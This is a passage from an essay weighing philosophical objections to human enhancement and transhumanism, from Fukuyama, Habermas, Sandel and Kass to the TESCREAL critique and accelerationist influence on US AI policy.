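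Bostrom is right about what enhanced people would deserve, but Fukuyama also worries about how they would behave. In a later interview, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, the podcaster Walker asked him whether Neanderthals would have had rights. Fukuyama said we would want to protect them from cruelty, but might reasonably refuse them the vote if their minds never developed past the age of seven. He compared this to how adults treat children. By the same reasoning, people far more intelligent than us might decide that we shouldn't vote.

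Bostrom's side can answer that the right to vote depends on a threshold of mental ability. A physicist and someone who left school at fourteen get one vote each because both are above it, and a gap of ten IQ points between enhanced and unenhanced voters would be smaller than many existing gaps. But if the gap were like the one between adults and children, the enhanced might raise the threshold, and they would probably have the power to do it. So Fukuyama's argument has little force against modest enhancement but a good deal of force against creating posthumans.

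Walker then suggested that upgrading everyone at once would be less bad. Fukuyama answered that unintended consequences were a separate danger. He had argued in 2004 that good traits depend on bad ones, so people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. He told Walker that governments would probably want to engineer people to be more compliant. Twentieth-century regimes tried to make people compliant with labour camps and propaganda, and failed because human nature resisted, but drugs and gene editing might work better. More's sixth amendment leaves such changes to each individual, but this protects people only where the state respects it.

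How much traits depend on one another is a factual question, and the answer probably varies. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, point out that larger brains used to require scarce food and make childbirth more dangerous, while rich societies now have plenty of food and caesarean sections. That explains why evolution might have left intelligence lower than we would like. Nobody has a comparable explanation for jealousy, so Fukuyama's caution makes more sense for emotions than for memory. According to *Wisdom of Nature*, beliefs about how far to trust nature influence both sides, including people who never mention nature.

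### Designed children

More's letter is about people who change themselves, while the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was concerned with people who change somebody else. In "The Future of Human Nature", published in English in 2003, he argued that genetic design would damage the relationship between a child and the people who designed her.

Suppose parents push their daughter to play the violin. She can argue with them, and at eighteen she can quit. If they chose her genes for musical talent, she can still refuse to play, but arguing won't undo a decision they made before she existed. Habermas thought that such a person might no longer see herself as the author of her own life, or as her parents' equal, since she could never choose their genes. He would allow gene editing to prevent a terrible disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree.

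The obvious reply is that nobody chooses her own genes, whether chance or her parents determine them. Habermas would say that genes inherited by chance do not reflect anyone's plans for her. His objection is therefore strongest when parents choose a trait to suit a particular plan, and weakest for traits such as resistance to disease, which help in almost any life.

This objection is a problem for those who would halt AI until a generation of enhanced children can work out how to make it safe. The children would grow up knowing that adults had selected them for a job. Max More also has reason to care about this, because his principle of Self-Direction rules out coercing people even for their own good. Editing the genes of adult volunteers would avoid the problem.

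Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, thinks enhancement would be bad for parents even if the children never minded. In "The Case against Perfection", a 2004 essay he later made into a book, he argued that people should treat their children's abilities as gifts and stay "open to the unbidden", a phrase he took from the theologian William May. In his view, parents who design their children lose that openness and humility, and become responsible for traits that used to be a matter of luck. Today a couple with a disabled child can expect sympathy and help. If everyone could select embryos, their neighbours might say that they had made their choice and should bear the consequences. Sandel feared that solidarity would weaken across society, because successful people share their wealth partly because they know they were lucky.

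More's *Hyperagency and Hope* responds to Sandel, who uses "hyperagency" to mean the drive to master everything, including human nature. The paper attributes Sandel's worries to fear of the unknown, not to any specific concern. That isn't fair to his point about solidarity, which is a specific prediction about insurance and welfare, and might turn out to be true. But calling something a gift doesn't settle what we may do with it. A pianist can be grateful for her talent and still practise for eight hours a day, and Sandel doesn't object to practice. He needs to explain why taking a pill with the same effect would be ungrateful.

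### Death and meaning

The physician Leon Kass would object most to More's first amendment. In the early 2000s, Kass chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, on which Fukuyama also served. He argued that people take life seriously because it is short, and that knowing they will die pushes them to marry, raise children and finish their work. He thought Homer's gods were frivolous because they cannot die, and that they can't be brave because they have nothing to lose.

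Fukuyama has a more practical worry. He told Walker that nobody wants to die, but that it would be a disaster for society if people routinely lived to very advanced ages, because new ideas often take hold only after the old generation has gone. He gave the examples of Castro and Franco, who both lived long past the point where their political careers should have ended. In a steady population where everyone lives exactly 80 years, half the people are under 40. If everyone lives 160 years, only a quarter are. Term limits and compulsory retirement would deal with some of this, but they would not help much if most voters had formed their opinions a century earlier.

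In September 2025 the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, a Roman Catholic, raised religious and medical objections to transhumanism in an interview with the journalist Matt Taibbi, reported in *On the "Ersatz Religion" of Transhumanism* (Taibbi, 2025). He called transhumanism a substitute religion for a secular age, which promises an escape from suffering and death. He said that living for 500 years in a broken world sounded like a curse, and he compared transhumanists to the Soviet planners who set out to remake human beings and produced misery. He also objected to brain implants that would keep people in constant pleasure, saying that if his son were hurt in a skiing accident, he ought to feel distress.

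More replied the next day in his newsletter with "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism", whose subtitle says that Taibbi and Kheriaty "get it wrong". His older writings already contain answers to several of these charges. The letter leaves each person to decide how long to live, so nobody would have to endure 500 years. In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, More argues that meaning comes from continuing to develop and doesn't need a fixed end. His sixth amendment asks for refined emotions, and a father who felt cheerful about his son's broken leg would not have those. The Soviet planners forced their programme on millions of people, which More's principles forbid.

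Kheriaty is partly right about religion. Transhumanists, like churches, offer answers to questions about death and purpose, but that is not evidence for or against those answers. Kass's claim about meaning is easier to check. American life expectancy rose by about thirty years during the twentieth century, and it would be hard to show that this made people less serious about marriage or work. Perhaps another thirty years would be just as harmless. Five hundred more years might not be, but no one has evidence either way.

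### The reversal test

In its report "Beyond Therapy", Kass's council wondered whether Americans should want to undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan, then said that it did not want shorter lives. Bostrom and Ord thought the council should have given a reason why the present length was about right. Their reversal test is a way of asking for such a reason.

In "The Reversal Test", Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspect that many critics of enhancement suffer from status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. One of their examples is a survey of California electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and others with many more power cuts. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with the reliable supply wanted to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper service with more cuts. In the other group, 58%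 wanted to keep the service with more cuts, and again fewer than 6% chose the reliable one. It is unlikely that most people in both groups happened to already have the service that suited them best.

Suppose a safe, cheap treatment would raise average IQ from 100 to 105. A critic says this would make the world worse, because people would get bored more easily and invent deadlier weapons. If we ask her whether lowering the average to 95 would be good, she will almost certainly say no, because there would be fewer cures for diseases and more bad decisions. So she believes that 100 is better than both 95 and 105.

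A critic who thinks today's average intelligence is best for society might be right, but it would be a coincidence. If the best average IQ could equally well be any whole number from 80 to 120, the chance that it is exactly 100 is 1 in 41. IQ scores also rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, so a critic in 1950 could have defended a noticeably lower average with the same confidence. Today's critic can keep her view, but she has to give a reason why the present level is best.

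Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons she might give:

| Reason for staying at 100 | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Evolution has already found the best level | Evolution favoured having descendants, in conditions very different from ours |
| Changing would be expensive | Rewriting school courses costs something once, while the benefits last |
| We can't predict the results | They might be better than expected, and intelligence also helps people deal with other risks |
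| We owe nothing to people who don't exist yet | Enhancement could also benefit people alive now, who would be foolish to make themselves less intelligent |

Some of these reasons apply to other traits. The human heart is probably close to the ideal size for the body, because evolution had time to adjust it and the heart's job hasn't changed. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean replacing a lot of doors and clothes.

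They also designed a stronger version, the double reversal test. In it, a chemical that no one can remove gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and most people would say we should use it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than before the accident. Almost nobody would put the chemical back into the water to stop this. But if we are content to end up more intelligent than we were at the start, it is hard to see why we should refuse the same therapy when the water was never contaminated.

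This argument is convincing for small improvements in intelligence. It is weaker for the large ones that extropians most want, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote, because a larger increase is more likely to overshoot the best level. Someone can think that an IQ of 105 would be better than 100 and still think that 300 would be a disaster.

The test also deals only with consequences, so it can't settle Habermas's question of whether designing a child wrongs her. And some critics pass the test. Bostrom and Ord accept that Sandel probably passes it, because he seems to think that parents already have too much control over their children and would like them to have less. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way for critics to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in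 fewer situations than they thought.

Not all conservatism is status quo bias. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with slightly better ones. A mother wouldn't exchange her son for a somewhat kinder and more intelligent boy, and we wouldn't call her biased for refusing.

### Losing touch with what we value

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, so he could accept the extra five IQ points. In "Humanity's End" (2010) he objected to radical enhancement, meaning improvement far beyond anything humans have achieved. He argued that we value many things because of the kind of beings we are. We care about marathons because the runners have bodies like ours, and we aren't moved when a motorbike covers the distance faster. A woman who became posthuman might find her husband's conversation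 about as interesting as we find a toddler's, and might lose all interest in novels. She might be delighted with whatever replaced them, but at the time of her decision she would be giving up things she loves for things that mean nothing to her.

Bostrom and Ord compare enhancement to growing up. Children's minds change enormously and they stop caring about their toys, yet we don't think it is bad for them to become adults. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Lewis's idea that something is valuable to you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully and were thinking clearly. On this view, posthuman pleasures might already be good for us, even though we can't yet appreciate them.

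The comparison with childhood has a gap in it, because billions of adults can tell a child roughly what growing up is like, and nobody can do that for a posthuman. Her later approval would not prove much either. If a drug made someone love counting blades of grass, she would approve of the drug. An extropian could suggest going slowly, so that the person can approve of each small change before making the next. That is much safer than one big leap, though a long series of small changes can still end somewhere that the person who took the first step would have hated. (Whether she would still be the same person is a further question.)

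Agar gives people a good reason to hesitate before they change themselves radically, but much less reason to stop other adults who understand the risk and want to try.

### Who decides what counts as a limit?

Some scholars of disability object to how both sides use the word "limit". Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, an American bioethicist, argued in "The Case for Conserving Disability" (2012) that disabled people have knowledge and ways of living that a society would lose if it tried to get rid of disability. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that a physical disability in itself makes a life different but no worse, and that much of the harm comes from how other people respond. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that more than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent, which outsiders rarely expect.

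More's test for a limit is whether it does harm. If outsiders misjudge how harmful deafness or paralysis is, they may also misjudge how harmful an ordinary memory is. Fukuyama wants to protect equality, but when Walker asked about Neanderthals, he was willing to tie voting to mental ability, a standard that some people with severe learning disabilities would not meet.

People adapt to bad conditions as well as neutral ones, so someone who is happy in a wheelchair may still want to walk, and More would leave the choice to her. The disability critique is stronger when parents choose for a child, or when a whole society comes to expect enhancement. The critique is also related to the charge that these movements revive eugenics.

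### The Vatican on limits and on AI

The Catholic Church has published three documents on these questions since the start of 2025. *Antiqua et nova*, the first, is a note on AI from January 2025. It argues that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not be mistaken for another form of it, because human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body and relationships. It also argues that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements. If that is right, enhancement can't make anyone more valuable, though it might still improve their life.

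The second, the International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), distinguishes transhumanists from posthumanists. In its account, transhumanists want to improve individual people while keeping humans at the centre. Posthumanists doubt that there is a human form worth preserving and would let the boundary between people and machines disappear. The Commission calls the transhumanist attitude naive and arrogant, and the posthumanist one a form of escapism. By these definitions More is a transhumanist, while Verdon, who gives the human body no special status, is closer to the posthumanists.

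The third is *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, by Pope Leo XIV. He complains that people now treat illness, old age and vulnerability mainly as defects to correct. He believes that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them", because people learn compassion and generosity when they need one another. He also fears that a society that sees human beings as something to perfect will more easily treat some lives as less worthy. He welcomes technology that relieves suffering, but says that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed".

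Illness often brings out compassion, but that is no reason to keep it. Nobody would bring back smallpox so that people could show more compassion. Leo agrees that we should relieve suffering, so he has to distinguish that from trying to abolish limits, which is difficult in the case of ageing. He counts old age as a limit, yet much of the suffering in old age comes from cancer, heart disease and dementia, which he presumably wants doctors to cure. Curing them would let people live considerably longer, even if no doctor wanted to transcend the human condition.

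Leo objects to AI for different reasons. He says companies and governments use it to make decisions about jobs, credit and public services that no one can explain or take responsibility for, and that a few companies control the data and computing power. He thinks aligning AI with human values is not enough if a handful of people choose the values. He also thinks it is sometimes responsible to adopt AI more slowly.

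More could agree with every one of those points without giving up any of his seven amendments. Likewise, Kass's objection doesn't depend on AI. He would object just as strongly to an anti-ageing pill that chemists discovered without a computer, and he would have no complaint about an ordinary malaria drug designed by AI. Kheriaty told Taibbi that pouring money into AI is a collective choice, not an automatic process. This is an argument against accelerationists, but someone who longs to be posthuman could accept it.

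The two kinds of objection overlap where AI would do the enhancing. If a clinic used an AI to rank embryos and nobody could explain the ranking, the parents in Habermas's argument could not tell their daughter why they chose her genes. More's fourth and seventh amendments would put computers into people's minds, which would give whoever controlled the software some control over the person. Leo's worry about a few powerful companies would be far more serious if one of them ran part of a person's brain.

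### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that many people accept technology for curing illness but are wary of using it to enhance healthy people. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19% thought it appropriate to do so to make the baby more intelligent. In a 2021 Pew survey, 77% favoured brain implants that would help paralysed people to move. When asked about widespread use of implants to help people process information faster, 56% thought it would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good.

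Pew collected all these answers before ChatGPT came out, and views may have changed now that more than a billion people use AI. The answers may also reflect the bias that Bostrom and Ord describe. But Pew's 2013 survey on ageing suggests that people don't simply prefer things as they are. In that survey, 56% of Americans said they would not want treatments that would let them live to 120. Yet the median respondent wanted to live to 90, about eleven years longer than the average American could then expect.

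## The objection that these movements serve a few and revive eugenics

Public doubts about enhancement have not deterred its funders. Elon Musk founded a company that makes brain implants, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put $180 million into one that works on ageing. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (First Monday, 2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that such projects, and the race to build AGI, come from an ideology that few people chose and that descends from eugenics.

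### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru studies the harm that AI systems do now. Torres used to be a longtermist, someone who believes that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do, because most people who will ever live may live then. TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman AI will soon transform the world), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space and re-engineering the universe), rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, which tries to reason better), effective altruism and longtermism.

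Eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and governments later acted on the idea. According to the University of Fribourg, California sterilised more than 20,000 people it considered "feeble minded", under a law it repealed only in 1979. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) writes that Gebru and Torres distinguish this wave of eugenics from another that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed able to improve people within a single generation. They see transhumanism as part of the newer wave, and think it kept many of the old prejudices.

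Critics also trace the funding, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and was an early backer of the AI laboratory DeepMind, along with Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud. The guide misleadingly lists $5.16 million as going to Musk's company xAI. That money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

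The same donors funded people who wanted to build AGI and people who feared it. Gebru and Torres think both views end up supporting AGI development, because those who hope for paradise want to build it and those who fear extinction want only a few careful people to build it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they accuse the movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability" for present harm. Among other examples, they cite Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

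Their other main charge is that nobody can make AGI safe because nobody can test it properly. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it has to carry, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification. Even the people trying to build AGI disagree about what it is. OpenAI's charter defines it by its ability to do most economically valuable work better than people, while Goertzel and a co-editor once defined it as a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. In 2022 Meta offered the public a model called Galactica that was supposed to summarise research and solve mathematical problems, among other tasks. Users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew it after three days.

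The claim that such systems cannot be tested is too strong. Medical schools examine doctors without listing every patient they will meet, and OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems found in testing. But testers can look only for the faults they think of, and they can miss more of them in a system with unlimited uses. Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres count among the TESCREALists, also thinks that a powerful AI could pass every test and still be unsafe.

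Gebru and Torres prefer AI systems that each do a defined job. One company that builds such systems, Lesan, translates Ethiopian languages. Investors backed out because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big models were poor at those languages. Giving up general systems now looks like a greater loss than it did when Torres told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism*, that there was no obvious path from systems like ChatGPT to AGI. General models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

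### Common ancestry

Gebru and Torres make three claims that need separate evidence: that the seven movements descend from eugenics, that their members believe much the same things, and that they share the eugenicists' guilt.

Julian Huxley is the best evidence that these movements descend from eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism", and the University of Fribourg traces his use of it to 1951, six years before the essay usually cited. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and in 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that people with worse genes were having more children than others.

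But the hopes that transhumanists attach to Huxley's word are older than eugenics. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1780 that people would one day prevent or cure every disease, including old age. The French philosopher Condorcet wrote in his last book, published in 1795 after his death, that human faculties could improve without limit. *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (Hughes, 2009) quotes both men, who wrote decades before Galton was born. James Hughes, an American sociologist who used to run the World Transhumanist Association, has an interest in showing that transhumanism has respectable origins. But he also writes that some progressives and socialists supported eugenics, including forced sterilisation, with disastrous results.

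Many other ideas also descend from eugenics. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem the founders of e/acc cite, devoted the last chapters of the same 1930 book to eugenics. Biologists still use the theorem, and nobody rejects it because of those chapters. An idea's origin is a good reason to check it for inherited mistakes. One possible example is ranking people by IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scheme for scoring members in which a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points. That penalty is a reason to distrust the scheme, whether or not its designers took the idea from eugenics.

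### Common belief

Torres applied the argument to e/acc late in 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Journalists were describing a battle between cautious effective altruists and accelerationists. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres argues that on a map of ideologies five feet wide, the two would be an inch apart, and the study of AI's present harms would be three feet from both. Torres is really comparing accelerationists with longtermists, since many effective altruists care mainly about poverty or animals.

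| Question | Longtermists, according to Torres | Effective accelerationists, according to Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Could AGI destroy humanity? | Yes, and it probably will if its aims are wrong | Verdon put the probability at zero or nearly zero |
| What should governments do? | Regulate AGI, though often little else | Stay out, and let many AIs keep one another in check |
| What should people maximise? | Value, such as the total amount of happiness | The energy that civilisation uses |
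| Should civilisation fill the galaxy? | Yes, if the people in it live well | Yes |
| Must future minds be biological? | No | No |
| What would be worst? | Losing humanity's long-term potential | A universe without consciousness |

The bottom half of the table supports Torres. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, jokingly made the same point when he replied that "doomer" was the word for a version of e/acc that excluded nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI-enabled warfare, which somebody had asked for on Twitter.

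But the distance between two groups on such a map depends on which questions the mapmaker chooses. If the question is whether to build superintelligence now, Yudkowsky and Verdon are at opposite ends, and Torres is close to Yudkowsky. The writer Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Brennan, writing in Asterisk, thinks the acronym explains something. Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue only because both assume that human minds are not special, that AI will largely determine the future and that our descendants should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both take voting for granted. But Brennan thinks Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who joins it. A donor may worry about AI and give a fifth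 of her salary for malaria nets without wanting to become posthuman.

Torres concedes much of this. When Sirius, who once edited a transhumanist magazine, said that many of the transhumanists he knew were ordinary liberals, Torres agreed, and said the term was supposed to capture a techno-utopian vision and "gesture at the worst aspects" of the movements. Torres described Hughes as a democratic socialist with little influence compared with Bostrom. This defence is reasonable if the subject is a few dozen rich and influential people, but it doesn't justify treating all seven movements as one, and any movement will look bad if it is described by its worst aspects. Few people call themselves TESCREALists, though Andreessen had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, according to Truthdig.

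Hughes is a good test of the claim because he is a transhumanist who shares many of Torres's political commitments. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) observed that most transhumanists had until recently been libertarians who gave little thought to equality. He argued that technology does not determine who holds power but gives people new things to fight over. The left had championed science for most of two centuries, and he thought it would lose public support if it only rejected new technology. He wanted a public health system to pay for enhancement so that poor families could use it too. In 2005 he surveyed members of his own association and found about two progressives for every libertarian among self-described transhumanists. Bostrom and Pearce had set up the association partly to get away from extropian politics, so the survey probably overstates the share of progressives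 among other transhumanists.

Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh have since replied to Gebru and Torres in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discuss what is wrong with the acronym and what a future without billionaires in charge might look like. Hughes agrees with Torres about who is in charge of transhumanism now. His abstract for a talk, IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?*, describes a "hegemony of billionaires, neoreactionaries, and corporations" within the movement. He concludes that the left should take it back, while Torres would abandon it.

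### Common guilt

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, wrote to the extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the bluntness of the sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racial slur to show how others would hear it. Torres found the email, and Bostrom published an apology in January 2023. He repudiated the message, called it disgusting and said he did not support eugenics as people usually understand it. He said only that the question of whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his field, and many readers thought this was not enough. Oxford University investigated, and Bostrom says it told him it did not consider him a racist.

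Globaia's guide mentions other messages from that year in which prominent members ranked races by intelligence, and in which some worried that the press would call them racists or neo-Nazis. So there was racism on the list, and it involved people who later became influential. The list's archive is now searchable, and a count of such messages, and of the replies that objected, would be better evidence of how common the racism was than a few quotations.

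The published principles contradict the charge of eugenics more directly. California's officials decided who could have children, while the Extropian Principles call coercion unacceptable even for a person's own good. The *Transhumanist Declaration*, the movement's main statement, includes autonomy, individual rights and reproductive choice among its concerns, according to the Christian Transhumanist Association. A critic reports in *Playing to lose* (Oxford University Press) that transhumanists therefore consider their programme "light-years removed" from the old state-run eugenics.

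Voluntary choice removes the worst feature of eugenics, but it doesn't prevent prejudice from having large effects. In the Indian state of Punjab, the 2001 census counted about 125 boys under seven for every 100 girls, largely because parents had aborted daughters. No eugenics board had told them to, and sex-selective abortion was illegal. Parents who could choose embryos by predicted height, skin colour or intelligence might skew the population in a similar way without anyone intending it.

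Torres told Sirius that editing genes to prevent a terrible disease could be permissible, and that the danger begins with enhancement, because someone has to decide which changes count as better. Max More would leave that decision to the person concerned. His answer is incomplete because parents, rather than the person or the state, decide for an embryo.

Torres also fears what longtermists might do in future. Bostrom has argued that if there is a 1% chance of a future with 10^52 digital lives, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than the lives of billions of people today. If the risk falls by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, the expected gain is 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20, or 10^30 lives. Anyone who took this literally could excuse almost any atrocity that seemed to reduce the risk.

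Brennan replies that philosophers treat such results as paradoxes to be resolved, and that people work on AI risk because they expect dangerous AI within decades, not because of a one-in-a-billion chance. This fairly describes how most of them behave. But Brennan also admits that longtermists struggle to say on what principle they stop following the argument. They rely on good sense instead, and some people in any large movement will lack it, as Bankman-Fried did.

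### The argument from interest

Other critics focus less on where these ideas came from than on who profits from them. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, the software engineer and writer Molly White calls effective altruism and e/acc a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. She asks which billionaires have adopted one of these philosophies and concluded that their own fortunes were indefensible. She acknowledges that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly. Her question is harder for accelerationists to answer, because a technology investor can follow e/acc by doing faster what he already does.

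The astrophysicist Adam Becker makes a similar case in his 2025 book "More Everything Forever". He calls the outlook an "ideology of technological salvation" that makes every problem look solvable by technology, and so makes the growth of technology companies look like a moral cause. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) draws on Becker and Torres. Maréchal notes that SpaceX told investors before its share sale in June that AGI was close.

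White and Maréchal disagree about whether accelerationists believe their own philosophy. White thinks it is mostly an excuse. Maréchal compares it to a cult, and says it took her until 2025 to accept that powerful people really believed it and were acting on it. Her view is more worrying, because true believers may keep going even when it costs them money, while people using the philosophy as an excuse will drop it when it stops being profitable.

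Neither view shows that accelerationists are wrong. People with a motive to make a claim may still be right, though their word alone is not enough. Whether slowing AI leads to deaths, as Andreessen claims, depends on what AI can do for medicine, not on his investments. The accusation of self-interest also applies to the other side. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Tallinn, who holds a stake in Anthropic, told people at the United Nations in September 2026 that the direction of the industry terrified him. Mathur suspects that supporters of regulation hope to sit on the body that writes the rules.

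A speaker's motive affects how much weight their testimony deserves. Verdon's company is developing AI hardware, so his support for a constitutional right to own such hardware adds little to the arguments he gives for it. Claims that go against the speaker's interests, such as Amodei's announcement that Anthropic would delay its next model, deserve more weight.

Interests also explain which ideas spread. Suppose a hundred writers hold different, honest opinions about AI, and investors publish, fund and quote the ten who want less regulation. The public then mostly hears from those ten, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. This is the most useful part of the argument from interest, and it can be true even if Verdon and his followers are completely sincere.

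### What accelerationists gained in Washington

Investors who wanted faster AI gained influence when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day he revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a senior adviser on AI policy.

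The government's AI Action Plan followed in July and called for faster permits for data centres, fewer rules and support for open models, all of which the founders of e/acc want. But it also proposed research on how AI systems work internally and tests for national security risks.

The accelerationists' biggest defeat came over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that clause. Much of the opposition came from Trump's own side. Seventeen Republican governors had written against the clause, and his former strategist Steve Bannon campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the effort to remove it because she wanted to protect children and musicians. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican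 congresswoman, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was there.

Supporters of the override tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that a president cannot override state laws by executive order. Later that month New York's governor signed a safety law for the most powerful models, as California's had done in September. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the states by statute.

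The override is also hard to reconcile with e/acc's own principles. The movement's founders want laws to vary so that society can find out which work best, and fifty states with different rules are such an experiment. An accelerationist can answer that a small company cannot afford to follow fifty sets of rules, and that one simple national rule fits Verdon's newer view that only simple instructions should come from the centre. But this answer is weaker because the override did not come with a national rule.

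Both sides of the argument have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want safety rules. AI companies are paying for both sides, so nobody can predict a company's politics just from the fact that it sells AI.

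By September 2026 the dispute over effective altruism had reached the armed forces. Mathur, writing in Imperial College London's student newspaper, describes a post from an account linked to the Department of War that showed Trump with a raised fist and declared that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Whoever wrote it did not think the two camps were close.

It is hard to say how much e/acc's philosophy contributed to this. Rivalry with China, a general Republican dislike of regulation and the investors' money might have produced the same orders without e/acc's arguments from thermodynamics. Mathur mistakenly credits Andreessen with launching e/acc together with Verdon, but the mistake is understandable because Andreessen's firm has done far more in Washington than the movement's anonymous founders.

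### Who would get enhancement first

Libertarian transhumanists could answer the fear that a tyrant would impose enhancement by saying that each person would choose for herself, but that does not help a person who can't afford enhancement. Hughes put this problem to them in 2002, and it still needs an answer. Rich parents would pay to make their children healthier, cleverer and longer-lived. If the advantage was large, those children could use it to keep their lead, and Fukuyama's worry about equal rights would then become a practical problem.

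Extropians usually reply that prices fall. Kurzweil likes to cite the mobile phone, which only the rich could afford when it barely worked and most of the world owned once it worked well. On this view, early buyers pay to develop a product that everyone gets later. AI's spread supports his argument, since more than a billion people now use it, many for free.

Evidence from medicine only sometimes supports him. The cost of reading a person's genome fell from nearly $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 today because machines took over the work. Embryo selection depends on fertility treatment, which after four decades still costs $15,000 or more per cycle in the United States because it takes skilled people many hours. The first approved treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease, went on sale in late 2023 at $2.2 million per patient.

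A year of HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 in 2000 and now costs less than $100 in many poor countries. The price fell that far because Indian companies made cheap copies, activists fought the patent holders, and governments and charities paid for the drugs. Millions of people died in the meantime. Hughes had argued that over-generous patents could delay enhancement and keep it from the poor, and the HIV case supports him.

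The wait also matters more for some enhancements than for others. If an enhancement costs $100,000 today and its price falls by 20% a year, a family that can afford $5,000 will wait fourteen years. If it is a memory pill, the family can still benefit from it after the wait. If it is embryo selection, any child born during those fourteen years can never benefit, because selection happens before pregnancy.

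A cheap product may still work less well for some people, even if nobody intends to discriminate. Scientists have built genetic scores mostly from the DNA of people of European ancestry. In 2019 the geneticist Alicia Martin and her colleagues found that the scores were on average about 4.5 times less accurate for people of African ancestry, measured by the variation they explain. If that held for intelligence, a score that correlated at 0.3 with a perfect score for a couple of European ancestry would correlate at about 0.14 for a couple of African ancestry. Selecting among ten embryos would then gain the first couple about 3.5 IQ points and the second about 1.6, at the same price.

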